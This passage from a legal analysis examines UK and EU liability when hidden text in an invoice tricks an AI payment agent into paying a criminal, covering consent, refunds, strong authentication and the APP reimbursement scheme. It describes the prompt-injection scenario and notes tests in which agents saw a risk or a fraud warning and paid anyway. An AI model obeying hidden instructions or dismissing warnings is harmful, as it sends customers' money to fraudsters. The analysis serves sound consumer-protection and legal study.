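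The bank would have a weak defence if it argued that its agent is a feature of the account, like the payment screen in its app, where a customer who types the wrong account number bears the mistake. The screen does not choose the number. A better defence would be a contract term that treats the agent's orders as the customer's. The Supreme Court accepted that express wording can widen a bank's authority. But in the EU, the Court of Justice held that a term letting someone act for the customer cannot lower the level of control expected of the bank. It also repeated that terms that lighten the provider's burden of proof should be treated as void. In the UK, the term would have to pass the fairness test for consumer contracts.

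A more speculative argument is that the bank held information the householder lacked, because only the bank's software processed the hidden text in variant A. In 1978 an Australian judge, McGarvie J, proposed that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would realise that the customer, knowing what the bank knew, would not want it to. The Supreme Court discussed the proposal in *Philipp* without deciding whether it was right. Even if it is, a court would have to decide whether a bank "knows" what its software has processed.

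### Lent cards and stolen logins

Banks and customers have long disputed payments that another person made with the customer's card or login. In the UK, many of these disputes go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints between consumers and financial firms. Coyle, citing its decision DRN-4898289, says that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may make that person's transactions authorised. She adds that the ombudsman often upholds complaints where the pattern of payments suggests fraud rather than genuine consent.

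Suppose a woman lends her brother her card and PIN to buy groceries, and he also buys a £900 television. The bank sees the correct card and PIN but doesn't know that she limited him to groceries. This comparison helps the bank in variant B, where the householder gave an outside agent the login and the bank never saw the £1,000 limit. It is imperfect because the brother decided to overspend, whereas a stranger redirected the agent's payment. If someone stole the card from the brother's pocket, nobody would say that his sister had authorised the thief. A single transfer to an unfamiliar account may also be part of a pattern that suggests fraud.

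By contrast, a customer does not consent to a payment just because a fraudster makes it with her login details. In a press release on a Polish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) describes a customer who was selling goods online when a fraudster, posing as a buyer, sent her a link to an imitation of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the fraudster used them to make a payment. The press release treats the payment as unauthorised, even though the bank had received the right credentials. The bank refused a refund on the ground that she had been grossly negligent, not that she had consented.

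The same reasoning should apply when a scammer persuades a customer to install remote-access software and then sends money from their computer. The scammer uses the customer's own session, but the customer has not decided to pay anyone. If the customer watches the screen and agrees to the transfer because the caller says it will protect their savings, the case is closer to *Philipp*, since the customer decided on the payment even though the scammer entered it.

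### Proving what the customer permitted

Many disputes may be decided on the evidence before these finer points arise. In *Eurobank Bulgaria*, the Court of Justice held that the bank must prove consent, and that a record showing use of the customer's payment instrument is not necessarily enough. According to Coyle, UK providers must likewise prove that they authenticated the payment properly and carried it out correctly.

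Osborne Clarke expects disputes about agents to focus on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. It recommends recording who gave consent, what the mandate included, which limits applied and whether the agent triggered a further check. Ashfords would also record the information the agent relied on and any warning signs it encountered. A bank that runs its own agent can keep all these records. When an outside agent logs in as the customer, the bank has only a record of the session, and another company holds the customer's permission. Taylor Wessing warns that a provider which cannot explain why an agent made a choice may have no proper argument against the customer's claim. The burden of proof could therefore have a similar effect to the narrow reading, even if no court adopts it.

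### How the four variants come out

The UK government's consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The consultation gave no guidance on how current law treats agents, so the conclusions below are arguments, and some are stronger than others.

In Variant A, where the agent is the bank's own, the better view is that the payment was unauthorised, because the householder agreed to pay bills and owed the recipient nothing. The bookkeeper comparison, the bank's best argument elsewhere, does not help it here because the fooled bookkeeper works for the bank. The main threat to this result is a clear contract term in which the householder accepted any payee the agent selected. It is uncertain whether a consumer court would enforce that term, and a bank might avoid litigating the point.

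**Variant B**, in which an outside agent uses the householder's login, is a much closer case. The bank can point to the correct credentials, the lent card and the honest bookkeeper. The householder can answer that they never chose this payee and that the hidden text was a forged order. They can also argue that they did not consent in the agreed form, since they gave their permission to an AI company and not to the bank. This last argument is stronger if the bank forbids customers to share logins with agents, because the bank can hardly claim to have agreed to a procedure it prohibits. Apparent authority also does not fit easily, because the bank believed it was dealing with the householder in person and so was not relying on anyone's authority to act for them.

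In the EU, the *Eurobank Bulgaria* judgment probably means that the payment counts as unauthorised. In the UK, the narrow reading still seems the better one, but an ombudsman or judge could reasonably disagree. Even if the customer wins on consent, the bank could still argue that sharing the login was gross negligence.

**Variant C, approval on a screen.** The payment was almost certainly authorised. The householder saw the amount, the builder's name and the account number, and approved them by the agreed procedure. Their false belief that the account was the builder's would not undo their consent, just as Mrs Philipp's false belief did not undo hers. The result might differ if the screen had shown only the builder's name and the agent had supplied someone else's account number. The householder could then fairly argue that they had approved a payment only to the builder. Otherwise they would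 have to rely on the UK reimbursement scheme for a refund.

In **Variant D**, an honest misreading, the answer should depend on who supplied the agent. If the bank supplied it, the householder gave an order to pay the builder and the bank paid the merchant instead. An invoice that shows two accounts is ambiguous, and on the reasoning in *Philipp* the bank should have asked before choosing one. The householder therefore has a good case that the bank cannot debit their account.

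If the householder used an outside agent, the payment was probably authorised. The bank received a clear order to pay a particular account and carried it out, and no criminal interfered. The agent made a mistake while doing the job the householder gave it, as a careless bookkeeper might, and carelessness alone does not usually take an act outside someone's authority. The bank would still have to make reasonable efforts to recover money misdirected by a wrong account number, as Coyle notes, but it would not have to refund the loss. On Taylor Wessing's approach, the payment would be unauthorised even in this case, so the bank would have to cover a loss caused by software that it neither chose nor supplied.

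## If the payment is unauthorised, can the bank still charge the customer?

If the £900 payment in the invoice case was unauthorised, the bank must refund it under regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* or, in the EU, under Article 73 of PSD2. The bank can charge the householder for the loss only if they reported the payment late, acted fraudulently, or breached their duties as a customer deliberately or through gross negligence. It can also charge them a small fixed share in some cases involving a lost or stolen payment instrument. Variant B, where the householder gave an outside agent the login, leaves the most room for dispute.

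### The refund comes before the argument about fault

The bank must return the £900 and restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. It must date the credit no later than the day of the debit, so that the householder does not pay overdraft interest in the meantime. The bank may delay the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities in writing.

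Banks have also refused refunds because they thought the customer had been careless. A Polish bank refused to refund the online seller who lost about €700 after typing her login into an imitation of its website. In October 2026 the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) held that the bank had to refund her at once, even if it believed she had been grossly negligent. The bank could then claim the money back only by proving gross negligence. The Court reasoned that if a bank could refuse at the outset, the customer would face the cost and trouble of suing.

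When the loss is £900, it matters a great deal who has to sue, because a bank that must sue its own customer and prove gross negligence will often find the claim not worth pursuing. The same reasoning seems to prevent a bank from refunding the money and debiting it again the next day, since the customer would again have to sue.

The UK position is less certain. Regulation 76 has the same deadline and the same single exception for suspected fraud, which supports the same result. But UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, and regulation 77 makes a grossly negligent customer liable for all the losses, so a bank could argue that it has nothing to refund. Coyle says the UK provider must refund unless it can show fraud or gross negligence. On that reading, the bank can refuse the refund at the outset.

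### The fixed share

A UK bank may deduct £35, and the equivalent under PSD2 is €50. Both deductions apply to losses from a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, which can be a card or device, or a set of procedures for giving payment orders, such as an online login.

Nobody lost or stole anything in the invoice case. A bank might argue that the criminal misappropriated the agent, but regulation 77 rules out the £35 charge if the customer could not have detected the problem before the payment, and the householder could not see the hidden text. It also rules out the charge if the loss was caused by the bank's own staff, agents or branches, or by a firm carrying out activities for the bank. In variant A, that could include a company that supplies the model behind the bank's agent. The householder should therefore get back the full £900, not £865.

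### Reporting in time

Under regulation 74 and PSD2 Article 71, customers must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay once they become aware of it, and no later than 13 months after the debit. A customer who knows about a payment and does not report it promptly can lose the right to a refund even within the 13 months.

The leading case concerns Veracash, a French company that offers accounts holding gold. It sent a customer a new card in March 2017, and someone made daily withdrawals from his account between then and May. French courts rejected his refund claim because he had reported the withdrawals too late, but he argued that the law gave him 13 months to report them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised payment loses the refund by delaying the report with intent or gross negligence, even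 within the 13 months. Chambers' *A Payment Service User's Duty to Act Without Delay on Unauthorised Payments* explains that in a series of payments, the customer loses only the refunds for those reported late in this way. The Court was interpreting the 2007 directive, but Palá Laguna (2025), a Spanish professor of commercial law, notes that PSD2 did not change the rule.

Suppose an AI agent is tricked into paying a criminal £900 every day for 30 days, and the customer notices on day ten. If the customer tells the bank that day, the bank must stop the payment instrument from being used, and the customer bears none of the later losses unless he or she acted fraudulently. Waiting until day 30 to report the payments puts refunds for the later payments at risk.

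Delegation makes it harder to say when a customer becomes aware of an unauthorised payment. A householder who lets an agent pay the bills may also let it check the statements, and the agent may log an odd payment without anyone reading the entry. The duty to notify the bank depends on the customer's own awareness, so an unread log entry should not trigger it. The 13-month limit still runs from the debit, unless the bank failed to provide the required information about the payment.

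### Did the customer break a duty by sharing the login?

Carelessness counts against the customer only if it breaches one of the duties in regulation 72 or PSD2 Article 69. These are to use the payment instrument according to its terms, to report its loss or misuse, and to take all reasonable steps to keep security credentials safe. Giving an agent a vague permission, or choosing an agent that a criminal can easily fool, does not by itself breach any of these duties. In variant A the householder gave no password to anyone, so the bank has almost no basis for arguing that the householder breached a duty.

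Variant B is different because, as Ashurst points out, customers who share payment credentials with an AI company may breach both their duty to keep them safe and their contract with the bank, which commonly forbids sharing. The breach must also be serious. A recital to PSD2 describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping credentials beside the card, where others can easily find and read them.

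The bank would argue that handing over a password is worse than writing it down, because the customer shares it on purpose. The customer can reply that a password given to one established company is much less exposed than a PIN in a wallet. Much would depend on what warnings the customer saw. Someone who signed up to a well-known service and never saw a clear warning was probably not grossly negligent, but someone who clicked past a specific notice about AI agents is in a weaker position.

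The bank's better argument may be intent. The customer is also liable for a breach committed "with intent", and a householder who shared the login knowing that the terms forbade it arguably meets that description, regardless of how careless the sharing was. The householder can reply that the duty is to take reasonable steps to keep credentials safe, and that someone who trusted the company to protect them did not intend to breach that duty.

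That answer does not deal with the contractual ban, but the ban binds the customer only if it is objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A bank that offers its own payment agent while banning everyone else's would have to justify the difference. It could say that it can test and monitor its own agent, but not software that logs in as the customer.

Finally, the householder may argue that sharing the login did not cause the loss. No thief obtained the password, and the hidden text could have fooled the bank's own agent just as easily. The householder can make this argument in the EU because the Court of Justice allows the bank to recover losses that resulted from the customer's breach. The UK's Regulation 77 states the link between breach and loss less clearly. In both the EU and the UK, the bank would reply that the agent could not have paid anyone without the login, which is true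 and may be enough to defeat the argument.

### How a licensed payment initiation service differs

A customer who uses a licensed payment initiation service avoids most of this dispute. The service is allowed to rely on the bank's own authentication procedures, and it must ensure that only the customer and the issuer can access the customer's credentials. A bank would struggle to argue that a customer was grossly negligent for using a service the law requires the bank to accept.

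The bank must still refund an unauthorised payment made through the service by the usual deadline. The service must then prove that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency. If the service is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately. If hidden text in an invoice fooled the service's agent, the bank would have a good argument that this was a deficiency.

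Some outside agents may need a licence they do not have. Taylor Wessing thinks a company could hardly offer a complete payment agent in the EU without being authorised or working with a firm that is. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK regulator has told firms to identify which of their agents' activities need authorisation, and that it is most concerned about agents that start transactions or move money. Using an unlicensed supplier does not make the customer grossly negligent, since few people know that a licence might be necessary. But the bank then lacks the direct right to compensation it has against a licensed initiation service.

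### What if the bank skipped strong customer authentication?

If regulation 100 required strong customer authentication and the bank did not ask for it, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This applies even if the customer was grossly negligent or deliberately breached the duty to protect their credentials, so the rule could determine who bears the loss in variant B.

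An agent acting alone has great difficulty meeting the requirement because, for payments ordered over the internet, the check must be linked to a specific amount and payee. A code that approves £900 to one account should not work for another. A householder who passed a check when setting up the agent in March could not have linked it to a payee the agent picked in June.

The bank can ask the customer to approve each payment, as in variant C, or rely on an exemption. Ashurst mentions exemptions and exclusions for payees the customer has placed on a trusted list and for payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement. Neither applies to a transfer to a criminal's new account. Under the EU's technical standards, banks can also exempt payments they assess as low-risk, but only up to €500.

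The outcome in variant B therefore depends on what happened when the agent sent the money.

| What happened at the moment of payment | If the payment was unauthorised, can the bank charge the householder? |
|---|---|
| The bank accepted the login and asked for nothing more | No, unless the householder acted fraudulently |
| The bank sent a one-time code, and the agent read it from the householder's messages | Only if it proves intent or gross negligence, which is easier when the householder shared both proofs |
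| The bank asked the householder to approve £900 to the new account, and the householder did | The question hardly arises, because the payment was probably authorised |
| An exemption applied | In the UK, only if it proves intent or gross negligence; in the EU, probably not |

The last row reflects a difference between the UK and EU wording. The UK rule protects the customer where the regulations required strong authentication, and an exemption removes that requirement. PSD2 protects the customer whenever the bank did not require strong authentication, and it does not mention exemptions. An EU bank that uses an exemption to make its agent more convenient therefore seems to accept the risk of unauthorised payments, however careless the customer was.

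A payment is not unauthorised just because the bank omitted a strong authentication check. Coyle writes that a provider that fails to apply strong authentication when required generally cannot show proper authentication and must refund the payment. This follows easily if the check was part of the agreed form of consent. Otherwise, the bank could still try to prove that the customer consented in another agreed way.

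This UK protection may not survive the planned revocation of the strong authentication rules, which the Treasury confirms in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*. Regulation 77 refers directly to regulation 100, so the customer's strongest protection in variant B would have no effect unless the government or the FCA replaced the link.

UK customers have a further protection for online shopping. If someone used the payment instrument in connection with a distance contract, the customer is not liable for an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A distance contract is broadly a consumer purchase made without meeting the seller, but the protection excludes some types, including gambling. The rule could help a customer whose agent exceeded its permission on a shopping site. It is unlikely to help in the invoice case, because the householder probably hired the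 builder in person and made no contract with the criminal.

### What the bank has to prove

If a customer denies authorising a payment, regulation 75 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and entered it in its accounts. The bank must also prove that the payment was not affected by a technical fault or "some other deficiency in the service". That last condition is hard for the bank to meet in variant A, because an agent that cannot tell the builder's invoice from a criminal's instructions looks like a deficient service, even if every computer worked as designed.

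Under PSD2 Article 72 and regulation 75, a record that the payment instrument was used may not be enough to prove consent or gross negligence. *Eurobank Bulgaria* applied this rule to consent. A correct login shows that someone or something had the credentials. In variant B, both sides accept that the agent had them but dispute whether the householder permitted this payment, so the record doesn't help resolve the dispute. In the UK, a bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must also give the customer supporting evidence.

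#### Agent logs

A good log records the householder's permission, the documents the agent read, the actions it took and the time of each. In variant A, the log would probably show that the agent received the hidden text before it changed the payee. That is strong evidence for the householder and could lose the bank the case. Keeping no log would not help the bank, because it must prove that its service worked properly.

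The order of events in a log is more reliable than the agent's explanation of them, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a payment afterwards that may not match what influenced its choice. In variant B, the bank may also have difficulty getting the log, since the agent's supplier holds it and may not want to show that its product was fooled. The customer may be able to obtain the log, but the law places the burden of proof on the bank.

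#### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide better evidence than logs. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two linked records, a Checkout Mandate for what the customer is buying and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Each has a receipt, and the parties can use the records in a dispute. According to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco, a customer who will not be present signs open versions of both mandates in advance, which contain limits, such as the allowed merchants and acceptable items, instead of a finished purchase.

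A valid signature can show that the householder's key approved particular limits and that nobody altered them afterwards. A court could then compare the payment with those limits, so the outcome would depend more on the mandate's wording than on the cryptography. If the mandate named the builder's account, the £900 payment fell outside it, and the bank would probably lose. If it allowed any household bill under £1,000, the payment would appear to comply, and the signature would become the bank's best evidence.

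The signature cannot prove that the invoice was honest, that the agent read it correctly, that the householder understood the limits, or that a thief was not holding the phone. In the shopping test by Debi and colleagues, the signatures stayed valid when hidden text had changed the agent's choice. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a proposal for connecting the protocol to other systems, treats the protocol as a source of evidence about authorisation and takes proof of delivery and settlement from elsewhere.

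AP2's stated aim is to provide supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. PayPal, which supports the protocol, says that accountability stays with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent. Neither PSD2 nor the 2017 Regulations give an AP2 mandate any special force, so a court would weigh it alongside the other evidence. There may also be no mandate for an ordinary bill, because the first version of AP2 concentrated on card-type payments with the customer present rather than bank transfers that an agent sends alone.

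### Variant D: who gave the bank the account number?

In variant D the agent sends the builder's £900 to the merchant who supplied his bricks. If the payment was authorised, the householder cannot use regulation 76 but may claim under the rules on defective execution in regulation 91 and PSD2 Article 89. These rules make the bank responsible for carrying out an order correctly unless it can prove that the payee's provider received the money. A liable bank must refund the payment and restore the account without undue delay.

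Banks have a strong defence in regulation 90 and PSD2 Article 88. A payment counts as correctly executed if it follows the unique identifier in the order, normally an account number and sort code or an IBAN. If the customer gave the wrong identifier, the bank is not liable for defective execution. Adding the builder's name to the order does not help the customer, because the bank is responsible only for following the identifier.

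If an outside agent sent the merchant's number, this defence should succeed, because the bank paid the one account number it received from the customer's side. The merchant's provider would have to cooperate in the bank's efforts to recover the money. If those efforts failed, the householder could ask in writing for the information needed to claim the money from the merchant. The bank may charge for the recovery if the contract allows it.

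The defence is much weaker if the bank's own agent read the invoice. Regulation 90 excuses the bank when the incorrect number was "provided by the payment service user". The bank would say the householder provided it by uploading the invoice, but the invoice contained two numbers and the householder chose neither. If the householder had handed the same invoice to a branch clerk who typed in the merchant's number, most people would blame the clerk. The householder's case is stronger still if the agent found the invoice in an email inbox and the householder never opened it.

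The bank could also argue that the order was whatever its software finally sent to the payment system, and that it executed that order correctly. This would let the bank make a mistake in writing the order and then rely on having carried it out accurately. The better view is that the householder's order was to pay the builder. The 2017 Regulations define a payee as the intended recipient of the money, which the merchant was not. A bank could avoid the dispute by having its agent show the householder the account number for confirmation, since the householder would then have approved it.

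The account-number rule does not prevent a refund in variant A. It protects the bank from liability for defective execution, but the duty to refund an unauthorised payment comes from regulation 76. If the householder never authorised the payment, the bank cannot refuse a refund on the ground that it sent the £900 accurately to the criminal's account.

### How far can the contract change these rules?

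Banks in the UK and EU largely cannot use their terms to make consumers responsible for anything an agent does. Both PSD2 and the 2017 Regulations prevent providers from contracting out of the rules to the customer's disadvantage unless a provision allows it. US banks have more freedom to warn customers that they will bear any loss themselves.

In the UK, microenterprises and charities have the same protection as consumers. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the small business in RUSI's original example would usually qualify. PSD2 lets each EU member state decide whether to treat microenterprises as consumers, so the same business could have weaker rights in the EU.

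Larger firms can agree to much less protection. Under regulation 63, their contracts may remove the bank's burden of proof, the limits on the customer's liability for unauthorised payments and the bank's liability for defective execution, and may change the 13-month time limit. These exceptions do not include the duty to refund in regulation 76. Under such a contract, a building company with 40 employees might still have to prove that it did not authorise a payment and accept liability for every order sent with its credentials. If its AI agent paid a forged invoice, its liability could depend more on the contract than on the regulations.

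Regulation 65 contains one exception that could affect consumers. It relaxes the rules for low-value payment instruments, including those that store no more than €500. If something about the instrument prevents the provider from proving authorisation, the contract may remove both the provider's burden of proof and its duty to refund. A company that designs a small prepaid wallet for an AI agent might try to use this exception by arguing that the wallet cannot show what the customer approved. The wallet would be too small to pay the £900 invoice, but an agent could empty and refill it many times if the customer had allowed automatic top-ups.

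In the UK, the main refund and liability rules in regulations 76 and 77 do not apply if the AI agent spends from a credit line under a regulated agreement, such as a credit card. Instead, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects the borrower when another person uses the credit and is not acting, or to be treated as acting, as the borrower's legal agent. Parliament wrote that test for people who borrow or steal a card, and a court would have to decide how it applies when the borrower gave the task to software and a criminal redirected it.

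## If the payment is authorised, does the UK reimbursement scheme cover it?

If the householder authorised the £900 payment, the bank owes no refund under the 2017 Regulations, and the UK reimbursement scheme is the main way to get the money back. The scheme very probably covers variant C, where the householder approved the payment on a screen. Variants A and B are harder cases, because the criminal deceived the agent and had no contact with the householder.

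### Who makes the rules

Parliament required the scheme in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 and left the details to the Payment Systems Regulator. The regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024) requires payment providers to refund victims. Its *Specific Requirement 1* (2024) required Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, to write the detailed terms into its rulebook. Pay.UK also monitors whether providers comply. The Bank of England has adopted much the same rules for CHAPS, which it operates.

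The government plans to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and give its work to the FCA. *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026), the government's April response to a consultation, says this needs an Act of Parliament and will follow when parliamentary time allows. The Payment Systems Regulator remains responsible for the reimbursement requirements until they pass to the FCA, which will then decide what to do with them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026, after a review found that some victims still lose money because of the scheme's scope and limits.

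The scheme's main figures, an £85,000 cap and a 50:50 split between providers, appear unchanged since it began. Pay.UK's current rulebook, *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2026), dates from 1 May 2026 and made only minor amendments. Freshfields gave the same figures that month.

### Which customers and payments it covers

The scheme calls everyone it protects a "consumer", including microenterprises and charities. To qualify, a charity must have an annual income below £1 million.

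To be covered, the payment must go by Faster Payments or CHAPS from the customer's UK account to a UK account that the customer does not control. Accounts at credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks do not count. The customer can order the payment directly or through an open banking firm, so the scheme does not exclude outside agents as such. However, a loss can still fall outside the scheme because of how the agent pays.

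| How the money leaves | Can the scheme apply? |
|---|---|
| Transfer to a criminal's account at another UK bank | Yes |
| The same transfer, started by an open banking firm | Yes |
| Transfer to a criminal's account at the customer's own bank | Perhaps not; the bank may have its own rules |
| Card payment, including one made with a card token | No |
| Transfer to an account held abroad | No |
| Top-up of the customer's own wallet, from which the agent then pays | Not to the top-up; to the later payment only if it is itself a qualifying transfer |

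The entry on transfers within one bank comes from Take Five's *Reimbursement*, a public advice page on fraud. Where the account is located matters more than where the criminal is. The Payment Systems Regulator treats an account with a UK sort code and account number as a UK account even if its holder lives abroad.

A criminal who hides text in an invoice to trick an agent also chooses where the money goes, and can choose a destination that the scheme does not cover. Limiting the agent to UK bank transfers therefore preserves a right to a refund that the customer could lose if the agent could make other kinds of payment.

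Even when the payment qualifies, a claim fails if the customer was party to the fraud or was paying for something unlawful. Civil disputes, such as a quarrel between a householder and a builder, are also excluded. Hogan Lovells' *APP fraud* explains that the provider has to prove that the claim is a civil dispute.

### Amounts and deadlines

The £85,000 cap applies to each claim. The regulator first set it at £415,000, the most the Financial Ombudsman Service could then award, and lowered it shortly before the scheme started. The regulator expected the lower cap to cover 99.8% of scams in full, though only 90% by value.

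A claim can include many payments from one scam, and the bank may deduct the excess, up to £100, only once. In the earlier example of an agent that sends a criminal £900 every day for 30 days, the householder can claim all £27,000 together and receive at least £26,900. If the householder notices three of the payments only after claiming, the bank must link them to the original claim and cannot deduct a second excess.

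The scheme gives less protection against small losses. It has no minimum claim, but a bank that applies the full excess pays nothing on a loss of £60. A criminal who put the same hidden text into thousands of invoices and took £60 from each household could leave every victim without a refund.

Once the customer reports a scam, the customer's bank has two business hours to tell the provider that received the money. That provider may send evidence until the end of the third business day, and the customer's bank must decide and pay within five business days. The bank can pause the deadline while it waits for certain kinds of information, but must decide before the end of the 35th business day. The receiving provider then has five business days to pay its contribution.

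The permitted reasons for pausing a claim are poorly suited to cases involving AI agents. A bank may wait for information from the customer, another payment provider, or the customer's "Agent", which in the rulebook means a representative such as a law firm or claims company. It generally may not wait for an AI company that is none of these, so a bank that wants an outside AI agent's log would have to ask the customer to get it.

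### Does deceiving the software count as deceiving a consumer?

Under Specific Direction 20, an APP scam happens when someone acts dishonestly to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds". The money must also reach someone the consumer did not intend to pay, or serve a purpose the consumer did not intend. The invoice case easily meets this second condition, because the householder intended to pay the builder. It is harder to say whether the criminal manipulated, deceived or persuaded *a consumer*.

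#### The bank's reading

Software is not a consumer, and the householder in variants A and B had no false beliefs about this payment because they did not know about it. The regulator's guide to the scheme describes the victim as someone deceived into granting the authorisation, but the householder granted authority in March for ordinary reasons, when no criminal was involved.

The guide also considers a close human equivalent, in which an accountant or lawyer carries out a payment order for a client and the payment turns out to be a scam. The Payment Systems Regulator says the scheme may cover the payment if the client "personally authorised the payment order". This implies that the scheme does not cover an order the accountant decided on alone. An AI agent that pays bills without asking is in the same position as that accountant.

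If that is right, the problem is older than AI, because a client whose accountant pays a forged invoice may already have no claim on the bank under either set of rules. But that client can usually sue the accountant, who owes a professional duty of care and often has insurance. The householder may not have anyone as easy to sue.

#### The householder's reading

The definition does not require the criminal to deal with the consumer directly, and the consumers it protects include companies and charities, which can be deceived only through the people who work for them. If a charity's treasurer pays a forged invoice, nobody would reject the claim because the criminal fooled the treasurer rather than the charity. The definition therefore already allows for deception through an intermediary. The bank can reply that the law has long treated employees' beliefs as their employer's, but has no settled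 equivalent for software.

A bank may argue that the payment is authorised because the agent is the customer's tool, which makes the agent's payment order the customer's own. It is then awkward for the bank to add that the false invoice misled only the agent. The bank can instead argue, without contradiction, that the householder gave a general permission, that the payment fell within it, and that nobody deceived the householder at any point.

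The criminal law of England and Wales once had the same difficulty. The old deception offences required a human mind to be deceived, so it was doubtful whether they covered lying to a machine. The Fraud Act 2006 settled this by providing that a person can make a false representation to a device that responds without human involvement. The householder can cite the Act to argue that lying to software is still fraud. The bank can answer that Parliament had to say so expressly, and that the regulator's definition, written 17 years later, contains nothing similar.

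The scheme's purpose supports refunding the householder. The regulator wanted to give the industry a reason to invest in fraud prevention and to have most victims refunded quickly, and its guide includes every type of APP fraud, whatever the method. It made receiving providers pay half because they supply the accounts that fraudsters use, a reason that applies equally whether the criminal fooled a householder or a householder's software. The 2023 Act is also broader than the definition, since it refers to payment orders "executed subsequent to fraud or dishonesty" without specifying who must have been deceived. However, it left the regulator to decide which of those cases deserve a refund. The regulator could therefore include deceived agents by amending its directions, but the Act does not include them automatically.

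#### Which reading is stronger?

On the present wording, the bank has the stronger argument in variants A and B. The word "consumer" and the accountant example both support its position, and a court would hesitate to override them by relying on the scheme's general purpose. Freshfields mentions the scheme only as an analogy that regulators might follow for payments by agents, which suggests it does not think the scheme clearly applies already.

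The outcome is less certain because providers had to write the right to reimbursement into their customer contracts, and UK law resolves ambiguous terms in consumer contracts in the consumer's favour. The bank would reply that any ambiguity is in the regulator's definition, not in its contract. The outcome is also less certain because a customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in each case and so has more freedom than a court to depart from the strict wording.

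This dispute does not affect Variant C. The criminal's text caused the agent to present the wrong account as the builder's, and the householder believed it and approved the payment. If an employee innocently forwards a forged invoice to a manager who believes it, the criminal has still deceived the manager, and the agent's role here is similar. The householder also personally authorised the order, as the accountant example requires.

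### The gap between the two routes

RUSI suggests that a payment by an agent may be too "authorised" for the ordinary refund but not human-led enough for the scam scheme. The householder would be excluded from both only if the bank showed that the householder's consent covered the payment and that deceiving the agent did not count as deceiving a consumer.

| | Deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the consumer | Deceiving the agent does not count |
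|---|---|---|
| **Broad reading:** consent covers whatever the agent pays | Scheme refund of at least £800 | No refund |
| **Narrow reading:** consent covers only genuine bills | £900 refund under the 2017 Regulations | £900 refund under the 2017 Regulations |

On the narrow reading of consent, permission to pay bills does not extend to a criminal's account, so the payment was unauthorised and the definition of an APP scam is irrelevant. This closes the gap without any change to the scheme. On the broad reading, the scheme covers the householder only if the word "consumer" is interpreted generously.

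The Payment Systems Regulator has given an answer that supports the narrow reading in some cases. It said that if a customer hands control of an account to a fraudster, payments the fraudster makes are outside the scheme but may be unauthorised under the 2017 Regulations. Hidden text that takes over an agent and makes it pay a criminal repeatedly looks much like such a transfer of control, but the comparison is weaker if the text only misstates the builder's bank details.

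The gap is a smaller risk in variant A, where the payment was probably unauthorised because the bank's own software chose the payee. It is a serious risk in variant B, where it is much less clear whether the payer consented.

In variant B, the householder can bear the loss even from an unauthorised payment if the bank proves intent or gross negligence over the shared login. The scheme has no equivalent exception for careless handling of passwords. A householder who ignored a clear ban on sharing logins could therefore be better off if the payment counted as authorised and the scheme covered it. A bank would certainly point out this odd result when arguing for a strict reading of the definition.

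### What caution can a bank expect from someone who never saw the payment?

Under *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), customers should pay attention to warnings from their bank or the police, promptly report a scam they discover or suspect, answer reasonable requests for information, and agree to a police report if the bank asks. The bank can refuse a refund only if it proves that the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence. It cannot use its terms to shift the burden of proof to the customer.

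The standard of caution does not require customers to choose a safe agent, set a low limit or check what the agent does. A customer who gave a weak agent very wide permission may have been unwise, but has not breached the standard.

#### Warnings that only the agent received

A warning counts only if it concerns the particular payment and gives a clear assessment of how likely it is to be a scam. A general notice against letting AI agents into an account meets neither condition. A bank that stopped the £900 payment and displayed a message that the account was probably a fraudster's would meet both. In variant B, however, the agent might receive that message and dismiss it. In the fake-shop tests described earlier, agents often noted a specific risk and paid anyway.

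The bank would see only that someone using the householder's login had read a warning and continued, so the householder would have to explain that software had done this. Since the exception concerns the consumer's own gross negligence, a warning that never reached the householder should not defeat the claim. The bank would answer that a person who lets software click through fraud warnings has chosen not to see them, and this argument has some force if the bank had explained that risk beforehand.

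A consumer also takes a risk by arguing that deceiving the agent was the same as deceiving them, because the bank can then argue that warning the agent was the same as warning them. The two questions can be separated, since the definition concerns whether the criminal's conduct moved the consumer's money and the exception concerns how careless the consumer was. But an ombudsman might not be persuaded by this distinction. A bank can prevent the dispute by sending the warning somewhere the agent cannot answer it, for instance by phoning the customer.

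#### Payee-name mismatches

When someone sets up a payment to a new account, the UK's payee-name check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name they entered with the name on that account. The bank then tells them whether the names match, closely match or don't match, or that it could not check. The payer can usually go ahead despite a mismatch.

If the hidden text changes only the account number, the agent will enter the builder's name with the criminal's number, and the check should fail. What follows depends on who receives the result:

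- **Variant A:** the result goes to the bank's own software. The bank can hardly accuse the householder of ignoring it, and the log would show that the bank had notice of a problem before it sent the money.
- **Variant B:** the result appears in a session that the agent controls, so the householder is no more likely to see it than any other warning.
- **Variant C:** the result reaches the householder if the approval takes place in the bank's app. If it takes place in the agent's app, the householder sees it only if the agent passes it on.

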